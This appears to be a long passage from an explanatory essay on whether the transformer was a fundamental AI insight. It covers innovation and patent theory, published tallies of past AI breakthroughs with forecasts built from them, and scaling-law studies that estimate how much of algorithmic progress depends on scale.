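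The 60% figure depends on a generous definition of a new combination. Suppose the first year's patents have the codes {A} and {A, B}, and the second year's have {A, B}, {C, D, E} and {E}. Youn and colleagues count {A, B} as reuse, and both {C, D, E} and {E} as new combinations, even though {E} is a single code. Adding one code to a familiar set also makes a new combination. In a 2011 working paper, Leeuw, Lobo and Strumsky sorted patents by four sources of novelty and found that reusing existing technologies had recently overtaken recombining them as the source of most new patents. The counting rules probably explain some of the difference between the two studies' results. Both studies found that original technologies had only a small role. Strumsky and Lobo returned to the contrast between combination and origination in *Identifying the sources of technological novelty in the process of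 invention* (2015).

A new code is not a reliable sign of a fundamental insight. Examiners assign codes for the features that make a patent new, so the codes do not list everything in the invention. When the patent office creates a code, it also applies it to older patents that fit. A category that examiners recognised only in the twentieth century can therefore have a nineteenth-century starting date, which may account for some of the slowdown after 1870. Patents also tend to cover small units of invention. The Wright brothers' 1906 patent, for example, covers a method of controlling a flying machine, not the aeroplane as a whole.

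Youn and colleagues say that their method can't be used to judge an invention's quality or importance. They considered measuring novelty by how far apart the combined technologies are, but that measure would make the patent for recombinant DNA, the technique that launched genetic engineering, look rather narrow, because 20 of its 24 codes come from the same broad class. The codes also need not correspond to principles in Arthur's sense, since a new principle may need only old components.

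Chemistry offers a cleaner test because chemists can identify the standard building blocks, called functional groups, in any small drug molecule. Teng (2025), in *Innovation through Recombination*, did this for patented anti-allergic drugs. Between 1990 and 2010, 79% of new drugs were new combinations of functional groups already in use, while 13% introduced a new group. Among drugs that reached clinical trials, those with a new group received more citations from later patents and a larger stock market response. But in a growth model that Teng fitted to the same market, removing recombination cut growth by 80% in the short run and eventually to zero. A new group is worth more than a typical new combination partly because people can later combine it with other groups.

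*When is an invention really radical?*, a study of tennis rackets, took a stricter view of novelty. It requires a successful radical invention to be new, to be unique, and to influence later technology. Only 6 of 581 racket patents granted between 1971 and 2001 met these conditions, and industry experts regarded two of the six, the oversized and wide-body rackets, as radical. Researchers can judge the first two conditions when an invention appears, but they have to wait years to judge its influence. AI researchers who call a recent paper a breakthrough are often guessing about its later influence.

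### The legal test of non-obviousness

Patent law also has to decide which combinations are more than routine. Since 1952 American law has refused a patent if the invention as a whole would have been obvious to "a person having ordinary skill in the art". This imaginary person knows all the relevant earlier work but has only an ordinary practitioner's ability.

The Supreme Court set out how to apply the rule in *Graham v. John Deere* (1966). A court first establishes what the earlier work contained, how the invention differs from it, and how skilled an ordinary practitioner was. It can also consider evidence such as commercial success, a long-unmet need, or other people's failures. Graham had improved a plough for stony ground, partly by placing the shank below a hinged plate instead of above it. The Court thought that any skilled person wanting more flexibility would have seen the same solution,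 and ruled the patent invalid. Henderson and Clark would probably call his change architectural, since he altered how existing parts fitted together.

The same day, in *United States v. Adams*, the Court upheld a patent on a battery with electrodes of magnesium and cuprous chloride that needed only water to start. Each ingredient was well known, but earlier experience had given practitioners reason to expect that such a battery would be impractical, and government experts at first refused to believe it worked. Results that contradict what skilled people expected are among the best evidence that a combination was not obvious.

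The main danger in these cases is hindsight, since almost any combination looks natural once somebody has explained it. Courts therefore judge a combination by what people knew at the relevant date, normally the filing date under current law. In *Graham* the Court also warned judges not to read the invention's own lessons back into the earlier work. The federal appeals court for patents later tried to guard against hindsight by requiring evidence of a teaching, suggestion or motivation to combine the earlier ideas.

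In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled that the appeals court had applied this requirement too rigidly. The patent in the case combined an adjustable accelerator pedal with an electronic sensor. Carmakers were already moving to electronic throttles, which gave designers an obvious reason to add sensors to existing pedals, whether or not any document suggested it. The Court described the skilled practitioner as "a person of ordinary creativity, not an automaton", and said that a combination is probably obvious if it uses familiar parts for their usual functions with predictable results. The justices acknowledged the risk of hindsight but didn't think it justified a rule that excluded common sense.

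Patent law's requirement that an invention be non-obvious is in effect a more precise version of the surprise test. It specifies the date at which obviousness is judged, who judges it and what that person is assumed to know. The bar is low, since the patent office approves hundreds of thousands of applications a year. An AI advance that would have been obvious to an ordinary practitioner is unlikely to be a fundamental insight, but non-obviousness alone is only weak evidence that an advance is one.

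### The transformer's parts

The transformer is a good test of these accounts because we know where most of its parts came from. Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues, most of them at Google, introduced it in June 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need*, a paper about machine translation.

Attention itself was three years old when the Transformer paper appeared in 2017. Translation systems in 2014 typically used one recurrent network, such as an LSTM, to compress the sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers, and a second one to write the translation from that list. They translated long sentences poorly. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio kept both networks recurrent but let the second one look back at every position in the original sentence each time it chose a word. It gave each position a weight and took the weighted average of the first network's outputs.

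In the transformer, the words of one sentence also attend to each other, which researchers call self-attention. Each position produces three lists of numbers, a query, a key and a value. To update a word, the network compares its query with the key at every position by multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. It converts these scores into weights that sum to one, then averages the values using those weights. For a whole sentence the calculation is

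Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the length of each key, and softmax converts scores into weights. The formula divides by √d because longer queries and keys tend to give larger scores. If their entries are independent with a variance of one, a score has a variance of d. Very large scores would put nearly all the weight on one word and leave the network with almost no signal to learn from. Vaswani's group added this scaling and ran several attention calculations in parallel so that each could pick up a different relationship.

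Self-attention also had precedents. In 2016, Ankur Parikh, Jakob Uszkoreit and colleagues at Google used attention without recurrence to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Uszkoreit later helped design the transformer.

The transformer's other parts came from earlier work. Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft introduced residual connections for image recognition in 2015. These add a layer's input to its output, which makes very deep networks easier to train. Jimmy Ba, Jamie Kiros and Geoffrey Hinton introduced layer normalization in 2016, which rescales the numbers inside a network to a standard average and spread. They designed it partly to help recurrent networks, which the transformer does not use. The feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, are a kind of small neural network that had been in use for decades.

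A network without recurrence has no built-in way to tell word order, so the designers added position encodings, numbers that mark each word's position. A few weeks earlier, a group at Facebook had used something similar in a translation system built on convolutions, a technique common in image recognition.

### How the accounts classify the transformer

The transformer was a new combination, but so are most patented inventions. Schumpeter also distinguished invention, the creation of a technology, from innovation, its commercial introduction. By this distinction, the transformer was an invention in 2017 and became an innovation when companies put it into products such as search engines and chatbots.

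Henderson and Clark's grid is more informative. Under it, the transformer was mainly an architectural innovation, because most of the ideas behind the components survived while the links between them changed a great deal. It was also partly radical, because its designers removed the recurrent component that had held earlier systems together. The effects on companies only partly fit the usual pattern. Google invented the design and, unlike Xerox with small copiers, soon used it in its own products, but OpenAI, a newer company, did more to turn it into a popular chatbot.

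In Dosi's terms, the transformer probably began a new trajectory within the existing paradigm of deep learning. Researchers still trained layered networks on large datasets using the same kind of chip. But they worried less about preserving information over long passages or dividing up the computation, and more about how much computation attention requires, which grows with the square of the text's length.

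Arthur's criterion gives the answer that depends most on how the invention is described. A recurrent network carries a running summary through a sentence, and Bahdanau's attention aided that process. The transformer lets every word draw directly on every other. If the purpose is translation, relying on this alone was arguably a new principle, although Parikh's system shows that it was not new to language processing as a whole. If the purpose is to make a machine that learns to use language, the base principle, training a network to predict text, was already in place. Arthur says that whether a principle is new to a purpose is often debatable.

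The legal test also leaves room for argument, although the American patent office granted Google a patent on the design in 2019. Researchers knew that recurrence made training slow, and the parts were all available, so a court could decide that removing recurrence was an obvious thing to try. But the leading translation systems still depended on recurrence or convolution, and few practitioners would have confidently predicted that a network without either would beat them with much less training compute.

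These verdicts differ mainly because the accounts serve different purposes. Henderson and Clark wanted to know why established companies fail, so they looked at which knowledge becomes useless. Arthur wanted to explain where radically new technologies come from, and patent judges decide who deserves a temporary monopoly. None of them asked whether a field understood anything better. A principle in Arthur's sense is an idea about how to use an effect, and people can have one long before they can explain the effect. Alexander Fleming saw in 1928 that a substance in mould might treat infections, and other scientists later isolated it and worked out its structure. Likewise, attention could be a new principle for translation and still fail the concept test.

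### If everything is a combination

Someone might object that all these distinctions disappear on close inspection. The 2021 article *Scientific Creativity* cites an analysis of 100 breakthrough discoveries and 100 historic inventions, all of which could be broken down into combinations. It adds that even Einstein's special theory of relativity combined existing ideas. If the railway, the turbojet and relativity are all combinations, then finding that the transformer is one too doesn't help decide whether it was fundamental.

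Arthur accepts the premise, writing that "To invent something is to find it in what previously exists." His reply depends on his view that technologies are recursive. A jet engine consists of a compressor, a combustion system, a turbine and other assemblies. Each is a technology with its own purpose and principle, and each consists of smaller technologies. An engineer can find familiar principles at every lower level and still find a new one at the top. Compressors and turbines existed before the turbojet, but nobody had used a gas turbine to push an aircraft with a jet. So breaking an invention into old parts doesn't show that its overall principle is old. British radar was the reverse case, because several people had already thought of the overall principle. In Arthur's view the most important British contribution was a component, the cavity magnetron, which produced the powerful microwaves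 that good radar needed.

The reply works only if people agree on which level they are discussing. In some fields, the subject suggests the level. Chemists treat functional groups as basic ingredients because the groups govern how a drug molecule behaves, even though every group consists of a few common elements and a sceptic could call all of Teng's new groups combinations of old atoms. AI has no agreed set of basic ingredients. Researchers can describe a model in terms of matrix multiplications, layers, whole architectures or training objectives, and they don't know which of these best explains what the model can do.

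This suggests that some disagreements about AGI are less direct than they appear. A researcher who expects AGI to need "another transformer" may mean a change at the level where self-attention replaced the running summary. Byrnes thinks the principle at the top is missing, so a better way of connecting words would not satisfy him. Evidence that researchers keep finding better architectures supports the first view but has little bearing on his.

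## Lists of past AI breakthroughs and what their authors counted

One way to estimate how often fundamental insights occur in AI is to count the past ones. Whoever compiles the list has to decide how big an advance must be to be included, because people can describe almost any invention as a combination of older ones. One compiler counted six advances since the 1950s, another counted 36 in about eleven years, and only the transformer is on both lists.

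### The Median Group's insights model

In 2018 Jessica Taylor and colleagues at the Median Group, a small organisation that researches global catastrophic risks, made the most direct attempt to count conceptual advances in AI. They listed major technical insights in the field's history and used the list to build an interactive forecast, which the group revised in 2019. They defined insights as "fundamental advances in our understanding" that let AI do more without using more resources. They wanted to separate progress in knowledge from progress that comes from spending more on computers, and assumed that AI could not keep advancing on computing power alone.

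This definition combines the concept test with a requirement about efficiency, and an advance can meet one without the other. Chinchilla did more with the same compute, but people probably learned little about intelligence from it. An explanation of why neural networks generalise would advance understanding, but it wouldn't count until somebody used it to build a better system.

According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviewed the model along with other AI forecasts, the group listed discoveries it considered at least as significant as the LSTM. The LSTM is an architecture, so the group was judging conceptual advances against a new method. *More Insight Timelines*, a forum post calling for a similar list for alignment research, expresses some surprise that the list starts in Han dynasty China. The Han entry is probably a method for solving simultaneous linear equations, which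 a mathematical text of the period describes. Its inventors were not trying to understand intelligence, and it belongs to the history of AI only because later researchers found a use for it.

To make a forecast, Taylor's group fitted a straight line to the discoveries since 1945 and found a roughly constant rate. The user then guesses what fraction of the necessary insights people have already found, and the model extends the line to estimate when they will find the rest. If we ignore insights from before 1945, the list covers 73 years up to 2018, so someone who thinks half the insights had been found by then should expect the other half to take another 73 years. If 90% had been found, the rest would take about 8 years, and if only 10% had, more than 650.

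Users who don't want to guess a fraction can choose a Pareto distribution for the number of insights required. This is a curve with a long tail, which leaves a substantial chance that AGI needs many times more insights than people have found so far. With a constant rate of discovery, the chance of reaching AGI within x years of 2018 is then roughly

P(x) = 1 − (73 / (73 + x))^a

where a smaller value of a means a longer tail. Epoch AI gives the model's forecast as 4% by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, with a median after the year 3000, though it interpolated some of these figures. Setting a to about 0.22 gives almost the same numbers. Setting it to 1 raises the chance by 2050 to about 30%, with no change to the list. The list can't settle which value is right, because it covers only the insights people have already had. Epoch AI's staff seem to have found the model unpersuasive, since they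 gave it an average weight of 3% among the five explicit models they compared.

### Barnett's catalogue of pretraining innovations

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in pretraining two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and the earlier models they built on. Barnett wanted to know how much compute researchers need to develop new algorithms, and therefore whether governments could slow AI progress by limiting compute, so he didn't try to judge which advances were important. Eight of the innovations change the architecture and nine are ways of spreading training over many chips. The others include methods for cleaning text, storing numbers with less precision and predicting how a larger model will perform.

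For each innovation, Barnett used the original paper to add up the operations its authors used to train all their models, including those trained only for comparison. He also recorded the speed of their hardware. The transformer's designers, for example, used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight graphics chips. Nine of the innovations took a negligible number of operations. Most of these are more efficient ways to compute the same result, so their inventors needed many chips to test them but no long training run.

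Among the other 27, the operations used grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and the speed of the hardware roughly doubled each year. Both grew much faster than hardware performance per dollar, so cheaper chips can't explain the whole increase. Still, about half of the 36 innovations used less compute than training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100s, a widely used AI chip. Barnett concluded that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He expected this to change somewhat if the trends continue, because by 2028 the median innovation would need around a thousand H100s. His estimates leave out failed experiments, which authors rarely report, and the later work of showing that an idea still helps in much larger models.

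Only three of those 27 innovations took fewer operations to develop than the transformer, and a 2024 paper on training models to predict several tokens at once used almost 10,000 times as many as the transformer did. So the amount of compute used to develop an idea is a poor guide to its importance. People who think AGI needs one more insight could take this as a sign that a small group might find it. But the transformer is only one case, and its designers worked at Google, so they had access to much more compute than they used.

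Few of Barnett's entries would pass the concept test. Engineers who split a model across more chips may save a company millions of dollars without discovering anything new about how the model learns. The scaling laws are perhaps the best candidates because they changed what researchers expect from larger models, but few people would call them a theory of intelligence.

### Alexander's six landmarks and the date of the next one

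*New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, lists only six breakthroughs: neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer and the large language model in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and long reasoning at run time in 2024. Barnett included every technique he could find in two families of models. The lists overlap little because he took deep learning for granted and excluded post-training.

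Alexander was answering people who say that AGI needs a new paradigm and must therefore be far off. He compares AI systems to species on an evolutionary tree and asks how recent the common ancestor of AGI and today's chatbots will be. He expects AGI to use neural networks, because the brain is one, and probably deep learning as well. Sceptics such as Yann LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus usually think the field went wrong with language models. So AGI might need a landmark as large as the transformer, or at most one as large as deep learning.

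He estimates how long this would take using Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something's remaining life tends to be about as long as its age. Suppose that today is a random moment between the last landmark and the next. There is a 25% chance that we are in the final quarter of that interval. In that case at least three quarters of it has passed, and the time left is at most a third of the time since the last landmark. More generally, if the last landmark was t years ago, the chance that the next one comes within x years is

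P(x) = x / (t + x)

The median wait is therefore t, and the 25th percentile is t/3. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, which gives a 25% chance of an equally large advance within three years. Deep learning was sixteen years old by Alexander's dating, which gives a 25% chance of an advance as large as deep learning within about five years.

The result depends heavily on how large an advance has to be to count, as the following table shows for five of his landmarks.

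| The next advance must be as large as | Years since, in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long reasoning at run time (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) | 4 | 16 months | 4 years | 12 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
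| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

An even finer list would give an even shorter wait. The last of Barnett's innovations dates from December 2024, about seventeen months before Alexander wrote, so the same formula would give a 25% chance of another within six months. But Barnett's list stops there only because DeepSeek published its report on DeepSeek-V3 that month. Someone who expects AGI to need an idea as basic as the layered network gets a 25% chance of one within twenty years, so they can accept Lindy's law and still think that AGI is probably a long way off.

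### Whether landmarks arrive at a constant rate

If landmarks arrived independently at a known constant rate, the chance of a new one next year would be the same whether the last came two years ago or forty. Lindy's law suits someone who has no idea what the rate is and looks only at the current gap, but Alexander's list also includes earlier gaps, which we can use to estimate the rate. If we date the first neural networks to Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958, the five gaps between Alexander's landmarks average about 13 years. At that rate, there is a 25% chance of another landmark within about four years and a median wait of about nine, which is close to Alexander's own answer.

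But the gaps between landmarks, which are 9, 43, 7, 5 and 2 years long, do not look like they come from a constant rate. If we use only the gaps since 2010, the average is under five years, and there is a 25% chance of another landmark within sixteen months. Progress may have sped up, or recent advances may seem larger now than they will later, in which case a list written in 2050 might leave out one or two of them.

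Barnett's dates have a similar pattern, perhaps for a similar reason. Nine of his innovations date from 2017 to 2020 and 25 from 2021 to 2024. Developers stop using a technique when something better replaces it, so older work is less likely to appear in a model from 2024. Developers also tend to cite their own work. DeepSeek developed five of the 17 innovations that Barnett found in its model.

The Median Group found a constant rate of insights, but the number of researchers has grown enormously since 1945. If the rate was constant, each insight must have taken more effort than the one before. Epoch AI points out that the straight line could be wrong in either direction, because researchers may already have found the easiest insights, or rising investment may bring the remaining ones sooner. Alexander thinks these effects usually cancel out, so that fields advance at a roughly steady rate.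 He expects AI to advance faster because its workforce is growing unusually fast and AI systems will increasingly join it. He therefore calls Lindy's law "a useful upper bound" on the wait. That is too strong, because it holds only if he is right that progress will speed up, and under the law there is still a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for another advance like the transformer.

The next landmark also might not be the one AGI needs, or AGI might need two. At an average of one landmark every 13 years, the chance of at least one within four years is about 26%, but the chance of at least two is about 4%. The Median Group's model handles this uncertainty better because it treats the number of missing insights as unknown.

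Alexander has another argument that doesn't depend on dates. He thinks new paradigms have mattered mainly because they let scaling continue when an older method stopped turning compute into results. Companies have no reason to risk switching while language models still improve with scale. If the improvement stops, he expects them to spend a few months trying existing proposals and then carry on from the same point. He says the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went mostly on scaling up, whereas a new method could use today's data centres immediately. If this is right, landmarks arrive when companies need them, and neither Lindy's law nor a constant rate describes the process. But he assumes that a good enough proposal already exists, and someone who thinks the missing idea is conceptual, as Byrnes does, would reject that.

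### A few large insights or many small ones

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about whether a list of landmarks is the right way to write the history of AI. In 2008 they debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether a single AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. Much of their disagreement was over how "lumpy" progress is, meaning how much of it comes from a few large steps.

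Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights could make a very large difference. He used "insight" to mean abstract knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier, as calculus did. His main evidence was human evolution. Chimpanzee and human brains have much the same parts, and only a few million years separate us from our common ancestor, but humans can do things that chimpanzees can't do at all. He concluded that a modest number of changes to a design can greatly increase general ability, and that a small team might find the equivalent changes for AI.

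Hanson answered with an argument from economics. He said that most growth comes from many small improvements made in different places, and that even famous inventions become valuable only after many further improvements by others. He thought intelligence was similar and consisted largely of a huge stock of specific knowledge and skills, so he had some sympathy for Cyc, the project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand. He explained the human advantage over chimpanzees mainly by culture, since people can copy one another's discoveries and add to them. If AI progresses in this way, no single team is likely to get far ahead.

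Yudkowsky and Hanson returned to the question in 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go from the rules alone and within days beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his view, because a fairly simple design had overtaken a large body of human skill. Hanson replied that success at one board game was weak evidence about general intelligence.

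Language models have since provided some support for both Yudkowsky and Hanson. One general design learns law, chemistry and programming from text, without anyone entering the knowledge by hand, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected than to Cyc. But the models depend on an enormous stock of human knowledge, and many companies have built them with broadly similar methods, as Hanson would have predicted.

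Barnett counted innovations without measuring how much each contributed, so his long catalogue supports Hanson less than it seems to. Hanson's claim is about shares of the total gain, and a list of 36 items could include two that produced nearly all of it. The *linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in ai* on the Effective Altruism Forum attributes 91% of the estimated efficiency gains at the 2025 compute frontier to two changes, the move from LSTMs to transformers and the Chinchilla correction. Yudkowsky could claim the transformer as a large insight, although it arguably fails the concept test. The Chinchilla correction is harder for him to claim, because DeepMind found it by training many models and comparing the results.

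## Scaling experiments: constant-factor gains and changed exponents

To determine whether a few innovations produced most of the progress, researchers need to measure each one's size in a common unit. Most use the *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which a new method reduces the compute needed to match an old method's performance. If a new training method needs 10²⁰ FLOPs to reach a loss that used to take 3 × 10²⁰, its gain is 3.

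These gains can differ between small and large models, though people often quote them as single numbers. A constant threefold gain is useful, but it only shifts the trend line sideways. A gain that grows with compute makes the line steeper, so it is a much better candidate for the kind of break that the trend test is meant to detect.

### When a gain stays constant and when it grows

Call the part of the loss above its minimum the error. Suppose the error falls as a·C^(−α) with the old method and as b·C^(−β) with the new one, where C is compute. If the old method uses C FLOPs and the new one has a gain of f, the new one reaches the same error with C/f:

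a·C^(−α) = b·(C/f)^(−β)

Solving for f gives

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β)

If the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is constant. If β is larger than α, the gain grows as long as both power laws hold. If β is smaller, the gain shrinks and eventually becomes a disadvantage.

For example, suppose the old method's error is C^(−0.1), where C is compute and the units are arbitrary. One new method has the same exponent but 13% lower error at every scale. It needs about a quarter of the compute to match the old method, because with such a small exponent, even a small reduction in error takes much more compute. Another new method has an error of C^(−0.2). It needs 10 units of compute to match the old method at 100 units, and 100 units to match it at 10,000. The factor by which it reduces compute grows from 10 to 100 without any change to the method.

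In this example, the second method's gain at 100 units also depends on which method uses them. The gain is 10 if the old method does, but 100 if the new method does, because the old one would then need 10,000 units to match it. The two figures agree only when the exponents are equal, so a quoted gain can be hard to interpret without knowing which method's compute it refers to.

### Removing improvements one at a time

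Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that better algorithms had made pretraining about 22,000 times more efficient in roughly a decade. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, investigated where those gains came from. They first ran ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They replaced a single component with an older one in each version and measured how much more compute that version needed to reach the same loss.

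The largest gain, 1.87×, came from changing where and how the network rescales its internal numbers. A newer way of marking word positions gave a gain of 1.44× over the original transformer's method, and a newer activation function (the simple non-linear step inside each layer) gave 1.17×. The choice of learning-rate schedule, which sets how large the weight adjustments are at each stage of training, made less than 5% difference.

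The gains also did not multiply. Gundlach's group predicted a combined gain of 21.7× over an LSTM by multiplying the individual results, but measured only 7.9×. For four changes made to transformers since 2017, they predicted 3.55× and measured 1.33×. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Replacing one part at a time would then exaggerate how much each part contributed.

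They added published estimates for three things they couldn't easily test: better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and *mixture-of-experts* designs (networks that use only some of their parameters for each token). The total came to about 76×, roughly 290 times smaller than the estimate they were trying to explain.

### Training LSTMs and transformers at many sizes

Gundlach and colleagues thought some gains might be much larger at the scale of real models. They trained the modern transformer, the retro transformer and the LSTM at sizes up to 20 or 30 million parameters. For each architecture, they tuned the learning rate at several sizes, subtracted a minimum loss of 1.9, and fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute.

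The error fell with an exponent of 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the retro transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach an error of 3.4, which is the combined gain from the ablations. It needed 29 times as much to reach 2.5. With exponents of 0.067 and 0.093, the formula above gives a gain that grows as C^0.28, so it nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute rises tenfold.

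### Kaplan, Chinchilla and a gain that comes from correcting a mistake

The other scale-dependent gain they studied required no change to the network. It came from dividing a fixed amount of compute differently between model size and training text. Kaplan's group concluded that a developer with ten times as much compute should train a model about 5.4 times larger on only 1.9 times as much text. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that both should grow by about the same factor, roughly 3.2. Later researchers traced the Kaplan group's mistake to small models, parameter counts that left out the numbers representing the vocabulary, and a warm-up period that was the same for every run regardless of its length.

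To work out the cost of the mistake, Gundlach and colleagues took the Chinchilla team's scaling law for N parameters and D tokens of text as correct:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4·N^(−0.34) + 410.7·D^(−0.28)

They then calculated how much a developer loses by following Kaplan's advice. At around 10¹⁹ FLOPs the two recipes are almost equally good, so the gain from switching is close to 1. The gain rises to about 3.4× at 10²² FLOPs and 7× at 10²³, because Kaplan's recipe falls further short of the text the model needs as compute grows.

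This gain depends on scale, but the correction doesn't change the power law for well-trained transformers. The gain shrinks at first, from about 1.5× at 10¹⁷ FLOPs, which can't happen when a new method simply has a better exponent. At very large scales the comparison starts to look like one between two exponents, because the shortage of text comes to dominate the loss.

On a loose version of the trend test, the Chinchilla correction is a fundamental advance. That seems too generous, since the gain grows with scale only because the earlier advice does more harm to larger models. The calculation also assumes that developers had been following that advice closely, and for many models nobody outside the company knows the training recipe.

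### Adding up the gains to 2023

Gundlach's group then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, their figure for the compute of notable models in 2023. In the paper's latest version, switching from LSTMs to transformers trained on Kaplan's recipe gives a 352× gain. The Chinchilla correction adds 3.7×, and the innovations they treat as constant-factor gains add about 2.6×, for a total of about 3,360×. Because gains multiply, they calculate shares on a logarithmic scale, where the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total. The first version gave their share as 91%, but at 2025 compute.

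The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the one from Ho's group. Better data, unmeasured innovations or an error in the exponents could explain the difference.

These totals are for a given amount of transformer compute. The rounded fits for the LSTM and the retro transformer give a gain of about 1,400× for a transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, close to the paper's 1,309× for the two scale-dependent changes together. For an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, the gain is only about 230×. Both numbers are correct, but the larger one is relative to an LSTM trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs, which nobody has built.

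If the analysis is right, much of what looked like a steady supply of new ideas was a few old ideas becoming more valuable as companies spent more. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, uses the earlier version's totals to compare a gain of 21,400× between 2017 and 2025 with a gain of only 155× if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOPs. Most of the 155× would also have come from the transformer.

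*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another explanation of the same results. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected to train large models. If they had been limited to small training runs, they might have looked for better ways to use them, as some university laboratories already do. The experiments show how much existing methods depend on scale, but not what researchers would have invented with only small runs.

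### Progress measured against different starting points

When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which old method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that differ only in training compute, which increases from each model to the next. The series becomes about 63% more efficient every year relative to LSTMs, but its gain over dense transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, stays at 2×, so by that comparison there is no progress. A comparison with LSTMs could therefore show rapid algorithmic progress in years when no one invented anything.

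The zero in this example depends on their assumption that mixture-of-experts designs have a constant gain. Forethought cites two scaling studies in which the gain over dense transformers keeps growing. One puts it at 7× at 10²² FLOPs and the other at 20× at only 10²⁰. The studies disagree too much for either number to be reliable, but if the gain does grow, the series makes some progress against dense transformers too. The 88% share would also be too low, because the calculation counts mixture-of-experts among the constant gains.

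The result of the trend test also depends on the baseline. A small refinement to the transformer looks impressive if we compare the refined model with an LSTM, because the measured gain includes the transformer's existing improvement over the LSTM. To test whether a new method breaks the trend, researchers have to compare it with the best current method at several scales.

### Estimates from the historical record

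The study by Ho and colleagues is observational. They collected results for about 230 language models on three standard text datasets and fitted a scaling law that allowed models to become more efficient each year. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly five to fourteen months. The figure of 22,000× comes from extrapolating this rate from 2014 to 2023. They warned that no gain of that size appears in their data, and that the extrapolation does not account for the possibility that some innovations work only at certain scales.

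They tested versions of the model in which the exponents change over time, and these fitted almost as well as the version they chose. So the historical record is compatible with changing exponents, but isn't enough to establish whether they changed.

Their estimate of the transformer's gain, 7.2×, is much smaller than Gundlach's, partly because they assumed that switching to a transformer lowers the loss by the same percentage at every scale, so they could not have found a steeper slope. Their confidence interval is also wide, from 3.3× to 45.7×. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* credits them with 60×, but OpenAI measured that figure on a translation task, and they cite it for comparison.

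Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raised a more basic problem. Companies choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. If those with better algorithms also use more data, a statistical model will attribute some of the algorithms' effect to the data. If they use less data because they are already ahead, the error goes the other way. In Whitfill's simulations, estimates of progress could come out at 16.5% or 93% a year when the true rate was 45%.

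Whitfill suspects that the estimate is too high. Controlled experiments put the exponent for data at about 0.37, but the original study, led by Anson Ho, estimated about 0.04 from the historical record. By a rough calculation, the study's rate of progress would then be about nine times too fast, and the halving time would be six years instead of eight months. Whitfill stresses that the exponents could differ for other reasons. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho later called the critique potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". He still thinks that progress has been fast, because several other methods give similar answers.

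A single rate of progress can be misleading in image recognition too. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that the compute needed for a model to recognise 60% of images correctly halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed to reach 88% halved every three weeks. Gains that grow with scale would produce a pattern like this, but the 88% estimate may just be noisy because few models reach that accuracy.

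### Whether researchers can change the exponent

Before the transformer became common, there was good evidence that better designs and training methods could not change the scaling exponent. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu used roughly 50 years of GPU time to train models for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech, and measured how the error fell as the amount of data grew. LSTMs and recurrent highway networks, two quite different architectures, had almost exactly the same exponent, 0.0656. Two very different speech systems also had matching exponents. Better designs and training methods lowered the error by a similar proportion at every scale, and the researchers wrote that they had yet to find anything that affected the exponent.

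However, they didn't test a transformer, and their language models were all recurrent. In 2020 Kaplan's group found that transformers improved faster than LSTMs as the number of parameters grew. *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (Droppo and Elibol, 2021) reported a similar pattern in speech, using networks trained to predict the next moments of audio recordings. The exponent was 0.167 for the LSTM and 0.197 for the transformer, so halving the error took about 64 times as much compute for the LSTM and about 34 times for the transformer. The LSTM was better at small sizes, so someone who tested only small models would have chosen the architecture that improved more slowly with scale.

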